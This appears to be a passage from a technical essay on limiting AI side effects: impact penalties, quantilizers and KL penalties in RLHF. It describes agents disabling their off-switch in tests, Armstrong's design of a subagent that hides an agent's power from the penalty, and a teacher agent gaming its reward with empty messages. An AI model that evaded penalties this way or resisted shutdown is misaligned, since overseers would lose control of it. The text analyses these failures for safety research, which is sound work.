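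In a made-up example, an agent has to cross a room and has two auxiliary goals, polishing a vase and reaching a window. If it does nothing, it could earn 10 points on each goal, so the scale is 20. If it knocks the vase over on its way, it could earn 0 points for polishing the vase and 10.2 for reaching the window. The penalty adds these changes, 10 and 0.2, and divides the total by 20 to get 0.51. With λ at 0.67, the agent loses 0.34 points. If it steps around the vase and could still earn 9.9 and 10.1, it loses less than 0.01 points.

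The method relies on a correlation between an agent's abilities to achieve different goals. An agent that stays able to achieve randomly chosen goals will often stay able to achieve the goal its designer should have given it. In the experiments, a penalty based on only five random goals was enough to prevent side effects, which is some evidence that these abilities are correlated in these worlds.

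Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small worlds. In most of them, the agent earned one point for reaching its goal, and the researchers subtracted two points for the side effect without showing the agent the deduction.

| The agent should not | Without a penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bump into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
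| Disable its off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Put a rescued vase back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stop a pallet that is already moving | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The table is a little unfair to relative reachability, which was tested with the never-acted baseline. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized gains as well as losses.

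The off-switch test is another case of the sign problem, and it shows why gains matter. An agent that avoids being shut down becomes more able to reach its other goals, so a penalty on losses alone lets it disable the switch. AUP penalizes this gain because it uses the absolute value of the change. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern with the never-acted baseline, but they also note that penalizing every change can stop an agent from making improvements people want.

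The weight λ was easier to set than Armstrong and Levinstein had feared μ would be. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished the tasks that end at a goal cell. Finishing ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary goal's value to zero, so the scaled penalty was exactly 1 and the agent's score for finishing was 1 − λ. In a range of values below 1, the agent finished without side effects. It seemed to Turner and colleagues that a designer could lower λ until the agent did something useful.

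*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, later applied the method to large, randomly generated worlds based on the Game of Life, where a careless step can disturb patterns of live cells. With a single random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects. This is better evidence than the results from the small grids, because the designers had not placed one known hazard on the shortest path.

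### Fires that start small

A penalty that compares only the next step with doing nothing can miss a process that takes time to grow. One second after the agent drops a match in a forest, it could still stamp out the flame, so it has lost almost none of its abilities. An hour later the forest is burning, but doing nothing for one more step wouldn't put the fire out, so the fire is now part of the baseline and the agent is penalized only for the bit of grass it singed at the start.

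Turner and colleagues give an example with the off-switch. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, and the agent has two steps to disable the switch. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling it now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250 points. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable it on the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, when it should be about 250, so the version of AUP that learned without a model of its world disabled the switch unless λ was above 1.

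The remedy is to compare the future in which the agent acts and then does nothing for some time with the future in which it does nothing from the start. If the action is lighting a match, the fire spreads only in the first future. The version of AUP in the table made this comparison over nine steps with a perfect model of the world, so it would not have counted any harm that began later.

Krakovna and colleagues instead add up the differences over all future steps, multiplying the weight by a discount factor γ at each step. Harm that begins after k steps and then stays constant counts for γᵏ of its full weight. With γ at 0.99, that is 37% for a delay of 100 steps and about 0.004% for a delay of 1,000. An agent could therefore avoid nearly all the penalty by choosing a process whose harm begins late. Setting γ closer to 1 helps only as far as the agent can predict what the process will do.

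When the predictions are good, though, this kind of penalty gives the agent a reason to add a stopping rule, which an effort penalty can't do. A worm that deletes itself after reaching a hundred computers leaves more of the world recoverable than one that keeps spreading, so the extra design work may now be worthwhile.

### The subagent that leaves the measurement alone

AUP also seems at first to impose a large penalty for building a maximizer, because it penalizes both increases and decreases in what the agent can achieve. If the maximizer obeys the agent, the agent can achieve far more, and if it competes with the agent for resources, the agent can achieve less.

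Armstrong objects that the agent can design the maximizer so that neither change appears in the measurement. Both AUP and relative reachability measure what the *agent* could do if it tried. So the agent can program the maximizer to interfere if the agent ever starts to pursue one of the auxiliary goals, helping or hindering the agent just enough to keep its success at the original level. Otherwise, the maximizer does whatever the agent built it to do, and since the agent never pursues an auxiliary goal, the maximizer never has to stop.

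He illustrated this with a robot on a grid, next to the parts of a second robot. The first robot's main goal is for some robot to press a blue button, and its auxiliary goal is for some robot to press a red one. It assembles the second robot without legs, programs it, and attaches the legs last, with an instruction to wait two turns. This never changes how quickly the first robot could reach the red button, so building the second robot incurs no penalty. The first robot then does nothing forever. The stepwise baseline compares its inaction with doing nothing, so the penalty is zero whatever the second robot does.

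A penalty measured against a baseline in which the agent never acts is harder to avoid, but only slightly harder if it applies to gains in ability. In another of Armstrong's grids, the red button is eight moves from the start, and the robot is penalized whenever it gets closer than that. A short corridor to the blue button runs past the red one, so the robot has to take a 28-move detour to avoid the penalty. A second robot could use the corridor and arrive in nine moves, because the penalty depends only on the first robot's distance from the red button. Building the second robot saves time if it takes fewer than 19 turns.

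This loophole closes if the second robot obeys orders, because the first could then shout at it to turn towards the red button as it passes, and the penalty would count that as an ability of the first robot. To avoid the penalty, the agent has to give up some control over what it builds. A measure meant to keep the agent weak therefore gives it a reason to release machines it can't call back, which is arguably worse than having no measure.

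Counting the subagent's abilities along with the agent's is the natural fix, but it would require a definition of a subagent, which nobody had been able to supply for the simpler rules against delegation either. Armstrong pointed out that the first robot might set a boulder rolling instead of using a second robot. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it decided to turn, and a robot with a fixed program is not very different from a boulder.

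A penalty on *losing* ability works better. Suppose the second robot needs legs and the only pair belongs to the first. Handing them over would leave the first robot unable to reach the red button, so it must keep the second robot obedient. Armstrong concluded that with the never-acted baseline, relative reachability still limits an agent that uses subagents and AUP mostly doesn't. He concluded that neither does with the stepwise baseline, which did best in the gridworlds. Krakovna and colleagues found a version of relative reachability that avoids offsetting with the never-acted baseline. It has no discounting and penalizes only losses, but it disabled the switch in their off-switch test.

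Even where the penalty still works, it protects only the agent's ability to undo changes. Armstrong imagined an agent sealed inside its own subagent, which has promised to obey any order the agent gives. The agent can formally still reach every state it could reach before, but it never gives an order, and the subagent remakes the world around it.

### Replies to the objection

Alexander Turner, AUP's main author, took the objection seriously. He said the main open problem for impact measures is that an agent can make its measured power differ from its actual power. He proposed dropping the auxiliary goals and penalizing the agent for becoming more able to achieve its *main* goal. An agent can keep its ability to achieve a random goal fixed and still benefit from building a subagent, but keeping its ability to achieve its main goal fixed would seem to defeat the purpose of building one.

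A commenter answered that the penalty still refers only to the agent's own actions. The subagent could disable the agent, so that nothing the agent did made a difference, and then pursue the main goal without limit. In the same discussion, Turner said he thought it somewhat more likely than not that the problem had no clean solution, though he hadn't yet thought about it very hard. The repair also made AUP less effective at preventing side effects. When Turner's team used the main goal as the auxiliary goal in the Game of Life worlds, the agent caused about as many side effects as an agent with no penalty.

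Other readers doubted that the trick would work with many auxiliary goals, since the subagent would have to hold the agent's ability steady on all of them at once. That would be harder than in a grid with one red button, but Armstrong replied that the subagent is intelligent and can satisfy many conditions. It also doesn't have to eliminate the penalty. Any useful plan incurs some penalty, so the plan that uses the subagent only has to incur a smaller one than the alternatives.

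One commenter suggested measuring how well *anyone* could achieve the auxiliary goals, but then noticed that this would give the agent a reason to stop people from getting better at them. The formula can't distinguish people from subagents, which is another form of Kinniment's attribution problem. The commenter compared it to deciding who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase, which depends partly on his age. They concluded that a robust measure would need a lot of specific knowledge about the world. Turner disagreed. He thought that responsibility was a distraction and that simple measures had already scaled well.

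Turner and Armstrong disagreed partly about which track record to extrapolate from. Turner observed that people had repeatedly declared AUP doomed over problems that turned out to be fixable design choices, while Armstrong observed that people kept declaring impact measures sound until he found a way to break them. Both observations are accurate, but they support different conclusions, because a measure that improves with each repair can be good enough for an agent that isn't looking for loopholes and still fail against one that is. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner presents AUP only as a way to reduce an agent's impact and states that he has no approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

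### Letting overseers supply the scores

Recent work applies the same form of penalty in settings where nobody can list the states or calculate what an agent could achieve. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces AUP's auxiliary goals with any functions that score actions, so several overseers can each contribute their own. The overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do, as long as their scores together flag actions that differ a lot from the most cautious option available.

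The paper also proposes adjusting λ as the agent works instead of fixing it in advance. The method uses statistical techniques that come with a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This improves on lowering λ and hoping to notice the dangerous range in time. But a guarantee about a rate is most useful when mistakes are small and frequent. An agent that makes 1,999 harmless decisions and then releases an unstoppable process still meets a target of one bad outcome in a thousand decisions.

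The change of scores also affects the subagent objection. AUP's penalty stays low if the agent's own abilities stay constant, but an overseer can give building a subagent a bad score regardless of its effect on those abilities. This protection depends on overseers recognizing what the agent is building. They would probably notice a second robot being built, but might not question a few sentences sent to another company's model.

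## Charging for unlikely behaviour instead of costly behaviour

A designer can also charge an agent for behaving unusually. The charge depends on how unlikely the agent's behaviour would be under a *base policy*, a reference way of behaving that people usually judge to be safe, such as what a careful human assistant would do in the same job. Dropping a match in a dry forest takes hardly any effort, but someone hired to paint a car would almost never do it, so the charge for it would be high.

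Limiting the probability of an action also limits the probability of whatever it causes, whereas limiting effort does not limit impact. If the agent is at most ten times as likely as the assistant to drop a match, it is at most ten times as likely to start a forest fire that way, however far the fire spreads. The designer can rely on this without defining "impact" or "subagent".

### Choosing at random from the top

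Jessica Taylor, the first author of MIRI's 2016 agenda, turned the idea into a design called the *quantilizer*. In an example from MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the design, the base policy weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. The agent then makes a decision in four steps:

1. It takes the list of possible actions, with their probabilities under the base policy.
2. It ranks them by expected utility.
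3. It keeps actions from the top of the ranking until their base probabilities add up to a fraction q, counting only part of the last action if necessary.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

Here is an invented base policy for the pink car, with q at 0.1:

| Action | Probability under the base policy | Chance of a pink car | Probability for the quantilizer |
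|---|---|---|---|
| Build a maximizer to do it | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.001 |
| Paint the car carefully | 0.0999 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Paint the car in a hurry | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Leave the car alone | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

A maximizer would always take the first action, whereas the quantilizer takes it once in a thousand decisions and otherwise paints the car carefully. When q is 1, the agent imitates the base policy. As q approaches zero, it tends towards taking the best action the base policy could take.

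The guarantee follows from the third and fourth steps. Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the base policy and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. An action that the agent keeps has its probability divided by q, and every other action drops to zero, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let E be any event, such as a forest fire. The chance of E given an action is the same whichever policy chose the action, so we can add up over all actions:

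P(E under the quantilizer) = Σ Q(a) × P(E given a) ≤ Σ D(a) × P(E given a) / q = P(E under the base policy) / q

A quantilizer makes no event more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base policy. The same bound applies to the expected cost of any harm that the designer forgot to put into the utility function. According to MIRI, the expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base policy when q is 0.1, and at most 100 times when q is 0.01. Taylor also proved that no other strategy within the same limit on costs has higher expected utility, because the best an agent can do is make the top actions 1/q times as likely.

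### Ten thousand decisions

Suppose the base policy has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in any one decision, and q is 0.01. The quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000. Over 10,000 independent decisions, its chance of causing at least one catastrophe could reach about 63%, compared with about 1% for the base policy. The agent could instead quantilize over complete courses of 10,000 decisions. But with q at 0.01, the upper limit on the risk would be 100 times 1%, or 100%, which guarantees nothing. A q of 0.1 for the whole series would keep the risk to at most about 10%, but the agent would have much less freedom to improve on the base policy.

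Quantilizing sets a weaker limit on decisions that work together. If an agent quantilizes n decisions separately, a particular sequence of choices can become (1/q)ⁿ times as likely. For example, if an agent writes messages one word at a time with q at 0.5, each word is at most twice as likely as under the base policy, but a particular 30-word message can be about a billion times as likely. If the base policy would write instructions for an unrestrained subagent once in a billion such messages, the limit doesn't rule out the agent writing them every time. MIRI acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

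### Why a quantilizer has little use for a maximizer

A satisficer may build a maximizer because the maximizer passes its threshold, and an agent with an effort penalty may build one to save work. A quantilizer uses utility only to decide which actions go on its list, so higher utility doesn't make it more likely to choose one listed action over another. Building a maximizer has a probability of 0.001 in the table because the base policy hardly ever does it, and that number would stay the same even if the maximizer were perfectly reliable and took no effort to build. MIRI says the quantilizer avoids delegating to a maximizer as long as doing so is "bizarre" under the base policy.

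Arbital therefore counts quantilizers as possible progress towards mild optimization that an agent wouldn't want to undo. Its article imagines an adversary who can make some outcomes arbitrarily bad, but only outcomes that are improbable to begin with. The adversary could easily ruin the plan of an agent that aims for one very unlikely outcome, so the agent does better to spread its choices over a range of good ones. The article also objects that if good long-term outcomes are very improbable as things stand, a quantilizer would tend to fall short of them as well. A cure for cancer is improbable under almost any base policy, and the rule limits improbable outcomes whether or not people want them.

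Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee is worth having. He divided an agent's true performance into the utility the designer wrote down and a hidden part the designer left out. If the hidden part can only be a cost, and the base policy's average hidden cost is at most k, the quantilizer's average hidden cost is at most k/q. But ordinary actions may also have hidden benefits. Suppose half of the base policy's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and half have a hidden cost of 100. The base policy looks harmless because its average is zero. But if the top tenth of actions by written-down utility all come from the costly half, every action the quantilizer picks has a hidden cost of 100. Carey proved that when hidden costs and benefits can both be unlimited, imitating the base policy is the only strategy with any guarantee.

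He also tested quantilizers in three simple games, using recordings of people playing them. In one, a car has to get over a hill, but the agent's reward depends on how far right the car is. Agents trained only to maximize the reward exploited its flaws in all three games, and the quantilizers did better on the true score. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in a game with a hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games.

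### Charging for the average departure

Developers of language models already charge for departure from a base policy, in a softer form. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they first train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the language model to score well on it. To keep the language model close to its earlier behaviour, they subtract a penalty:

E[U] − β × KL

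KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the new policy P and the base policy D:

KL = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / D(a))

The formula takes the logarithm of how many times likelier each action has become, and averages it over the actions the new policy takes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. If the new policy always takes an action that used to have a one-in-a-hundred chance, the penalty is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. For a one-in-a-million action, it is about 13.8 nats.

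This has the same form as U − λC, with KL in place of effort and the base policy in place of the null action. The earlier derivation therefore limits KL to the range of U divided by β. Unlike a limit on effort, this one carries over to outcomes, by a theorem known as the *data-processing inequality*. Consider the divergence for actions and outcomes taken together. We can split it in two ways:

KL(both) = KL(actions) + average KL(outcomes, given the action)

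KL(both) = KL(outcomes) + average KL(actions, given the outcome)

In the first line, the last term is zero, because the world responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it. In the second, the last term can't be negative. So

KL(outcomes) ≤ KL(actions)

In other words, someone who sees only the results has no better evidence about which policy the agent followed than someone who watched every action. The inequality covers outcomes the agent causes through worms, fires and subagents as well as those it causes directly. It would fail only if people or other agents reacted to the agent's policy itself and not just to its actions.

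### How much one nat buys

A limit on KL is much weaker than a quantilizer's limit, because it applies to an average. The agent can behave exactly as usual most of the time and save its whole allowance for one rare event. If an event has probability p under the base policy, the largest probability x that a budget of B nats allows is the solution of

x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)) = B

The table below covers an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy. The last column is for a quantilizer with 1/q equal to e^B, whose KL cannot exceed the same budget.

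| Budget in nats | Largest chance under a KL budget | Largest chance under the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.00011% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.00027% |
| 4.6 | 38% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 76% | 2.2% |

One nat lets a one-in-a-million event happen almost one time in ten. This is the worst case, though, in which the agent uses its whole budget on the catastrophe. An agent with a penalty and a limited utility function would behave better, at least if it solved its problem exactly. The formula for its policy appears in *GARDO* (2025), a paper about diffusion models, which mostly generate images:

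P(a) is proportional to D(a) × e^(U(a)/β)

If U lies between 0 and 1, no action's probability rises by more than a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

In the earlier example with three plans, the agent never chose the careful plan, however much we charged for effort. The careful plan had a utility of 0.95 and the extreme plan 0.999. Suppose the base policy does nothing 99% of the time, takes the careful plan 1% of the time and takes the extreme plan once in a million times. With β at 0.1, the agent takes the careful plan about 99.2% of the time, does nothing 0.7% of the time and takes the extreme plan 0.016% of the time. The careful plan is the most likely plan for any β between about 0.005 and 0.2. Charging for unlikely behaviour works here because the extreme plan, though it takes less effort than the careful plan, is 10,000 times rarer under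 the base policy.

But that depends on the base policy's probabilities. If the base policy made the extreme plan as likely as the careful one, the agent would prefer the extreme plan at every β, because it has the higher utility. An extreme plan incurs little penalty when the base policy gives it a reasonable probability, which can happen in several ways.

### Imitators that can't rule anything out

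Designers rarely have access to the policy they trust, so they train a model to imitate people, using records of what those people did. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that limiting how far an agent departs from the imitator may be a poor way to limit how far it departs from the people's behaviour.

Suppose a person would never press a certain button, but the imitator, trained on a limited sample of the person's behaviour, assigns a one-in-a-thousand chance to pressing it. The imitator is excellent by the usual measure, because the person's divergence from it is only about 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes presses the button and the person never does.

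Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computer program that could describe how people behave. The imitator starts by giving a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, then shifts weight towards the programs that predicted people's actions well. Cohen and colleagues ask what this imitator predicts after an event that has never happened before. The proof runs roughly as follows:

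1. Take any program that fits people's past behaviour. It has a twin that makes the same predictions until the new event, and after it predicts that people will pursue the agent's utility function almost as well as possible.
2. Since the event has never happened, the records fit both programs equally well.
3. The twin is longer by some number of bits, Δ, which is enough to describe the event, the utility function, a target score and a search for a policy that reaches it.
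4. The imitator must therefore give the twin at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.

An agent can wait for such an event and then switch to the twin's behaviour for a single charge of about Δ bits. If Δ were 100 bits, for illustration, the charge would be 69 nats. Spread over a million later actions, that is less than 0.0001 nats per action, so a per-action limit that looked strict might allow it. The size of the charge doesn't depend on how safe the people were.

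More data helps very little. As the records grow, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet gets more complicated, so Δ rises. But Cohen and colleagues proved that Δ rises more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, the reverse of the busy beaver function, which outgrows every computable function. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous data sets.

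The theorem shows that near-maximal pursuit of the utility function incurs little penalty, but it doesn't show that this pursuit is harmful. To argue that it is, Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier arguments that a capable agent could get the most reward by taking control of whatever determines the reward. They also use an imitator that is impossible to build, since no computer can run every program. They defend it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and infer that better imitators alone won't remove the problem.

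### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens in practice by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, a language model that had learned only to predict text, played the student and also served as the base policy. The agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each of the student's replies, depending on how positive another program judged the reply's tone to be. The researchers first tried a fixed penalty for departing from Mixtral. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. They then built an agent whose total departure from Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

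With 20 nats, the agent, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages. The student tended to send back an empty reply, which the program scored as neutral, worth 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies and so more reward. With 10 nats, it used almost the whole budget to shift towards empty messages, but sent them only part of the time.

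Most of the charge came from the first few messages. After several silent turns, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost nothing to the charge. With the same total budget, empty messages were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though the average departure per word was smaller. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per word.

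GPT-3.5, another language model, compared pairs of conversations and picked the original Mixtral teacher over the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations (the odds that correspond to 10 nats) has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agent's behaviour stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral's but was more than 10 nats from that of the people who wrote Mixtral's training data.

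The experiment supports only part of the theory. The theorem requires a behaviour that is simple because it scores well. Silence was simple and scored well, but its high score did not make it simple. The teacher's silence also wasn't catastrophic. The experiment included only seven training runs, and the researchers discarded one because the agent had learned too little.

Their proposed remedy is an imitator that asks for help. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about how people behave and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives. Here is an invented case with three hypotheses:

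| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the customer | 60% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Look up the order | 39.9% | 49.99% | 30% | 30% |
| Start an unsupervised agent | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |

The last column adds up to 80%, and the imitator hands the decision to a person the other 20% of the time. If the true description of the people is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. Limiting how far an agent departs from the imitator is then at least as strict as limiting how far it departs from the people, and under any finite limit the agent can't do anything the people would never do. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the imitator's need for help fades over time, but they couldn't test the imitator because nobody knows how to compute it efficiently.

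### When the more extreme plan costs less

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies a different weakness, which remains even if the designer trusts the base policy. Suppose the reward is the sum of true utility and an error. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, then some policies earn arbitrarily high reward with a KL divergence close to zero, but have no more true utility than the base policy.

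Say that the base policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ and averages zero. The agent makes such rewards more common, raising their probability to 10/t, and otherwise behaves as before. This adds at least about 10 to its average reward:

| Size of reward, t | Chance under the base policy | Chance for the agent | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | one in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
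| 10,000 | one in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | one in a quintillion | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

The agent can get the same average reward with a smaller KL penalty by pursuing larger, rarer errors. Effort penalties sometimes favoured the extreme plan because it took less work, while the KL penalty favours it because the agent only has to carry it out occasionally.

The result depends heavily on the shape of the error. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, weakening the penalty leads to ever higher true utility. They also scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts with two publicly available reward models, and the scores looked light-tailed. A deliberate search for high-scoring text found nothing that would give an agent a large reward for a small divergence, although it couldn't cover all possible texts.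 They suspect that the errors in real reward models aren't independent of true utility, which would make the theorem less reassuring.

A limited reward prevents this failure, but it can also give an agent the wrong goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which has no reason to avoid enormous losses if every loss beyond some size counts the same.

### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

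Researchers have since accepted the result about heavy tails and looked for alternatives to a plain KL penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with the *Rényi divergence*, which averages a power of the ratio P(a)/D(a) before taking the logarithm. Very large ratios therefore count for much more than under KL. At order 2, which averages the ratio itself, a budget of one nat lets a one-in-a-million event reach a probability of about 0.13%, compared with 9.5% under KL. As the order rises, the measure approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio, which is the quantity a quantilizer limits. The paper proves that a fixed budget limits the average reward when rewards have *sub-Weibull* tails, a class that includes many heavy-tailed distributions but not power laws like the one in the table.

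*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) limits the reward instead. Its method scores a response by the estimated probability that people would prefer it to a reference response, so the reward stays between 0 and 1. Combined with a KL penalty of weight β, this would keep any response from becoming more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was before this training.

Other researchers prefer to weaken the tie to the base policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says the KL penalty is the most common way to keep a reward model accurate during training, but that it also limits how much the language model can learn. The paper instead steers training towards policies where small changes make little difference to the reward, on the view that the reward model is more accurate there. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward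 Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses. Dropping the KL penalty led the language model to exploit an ordinary reward model's errors, but improved its performance when the reward model was pessimistic.

These are reasonable ways to get better answers from a chatbot. But a developer who drops the penalty can no longer rely on the data-processing inequality, which provides the only limit here on consequences nobody thought to score. If the reward model judges only the text of an instruction to another agent, pessimism about unfamiliar text won't help much when the instruction looks ordinary.

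### What the base policy already does

Every limit in this section is a multiple of something the base policy does, so the base policy must very rarely take extreme actions that require little effort. A designer can achieve this with an incompetent base policy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes conditions under which a highly capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. A robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over. In the paper's example of an electricity grid, a coding agent that acts at random would struggle even to get a software change accepted. The paper also proves that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results.

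A quantilizer with a random base policy would be safe for the same reason. Random keystrokes almost never produce a working computer worm, and making one 100 times more likely would still leave it very unlikely. But random keystrokes almost never order pink paint either. A useful base policy has to do the job fairly often, so it needs some competence, which usually comes from imitating people or using a trained language model. Competent people and models can also do harmful things, and occasionally do.

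They also start other agents. Suppose a base policy delegates to another agent in 5% of its decisions, and in one of every 500 delegations it sets no limit on what the new agent may do, which makes one decision in 10,000. If instructions without a limit have the highest expected utility, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 will give them in one decision out of 100, and over 100 independent decisions the chance of at least one is 63%. The quantilizer does not limit delegation in general, because the agent could delegate in every decision without exceeding the hundredfold increase in probability that q allows. A designer could remove delegation from the base policy, but would then have to recognize it in every form, which is also why the simpler rules against subagents failed.

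Testing can't easily establish that the base policy is safe enough. To be 95% confident that it causes a catastrophe less than once in a million decisions, a designer would need to watch about three million decisions without one, and the result would apply only to the test conditions. The guarantee is relative to what the base policy would cause now, and an action can have larger consequences now than it did when people recorded it. An assistant who typed "keep working on this until it's done" into a computer in 2015 would have achieved nothing. A model that learned from that assistant may still type it just as often, and today a capable agent may receive the instruction.
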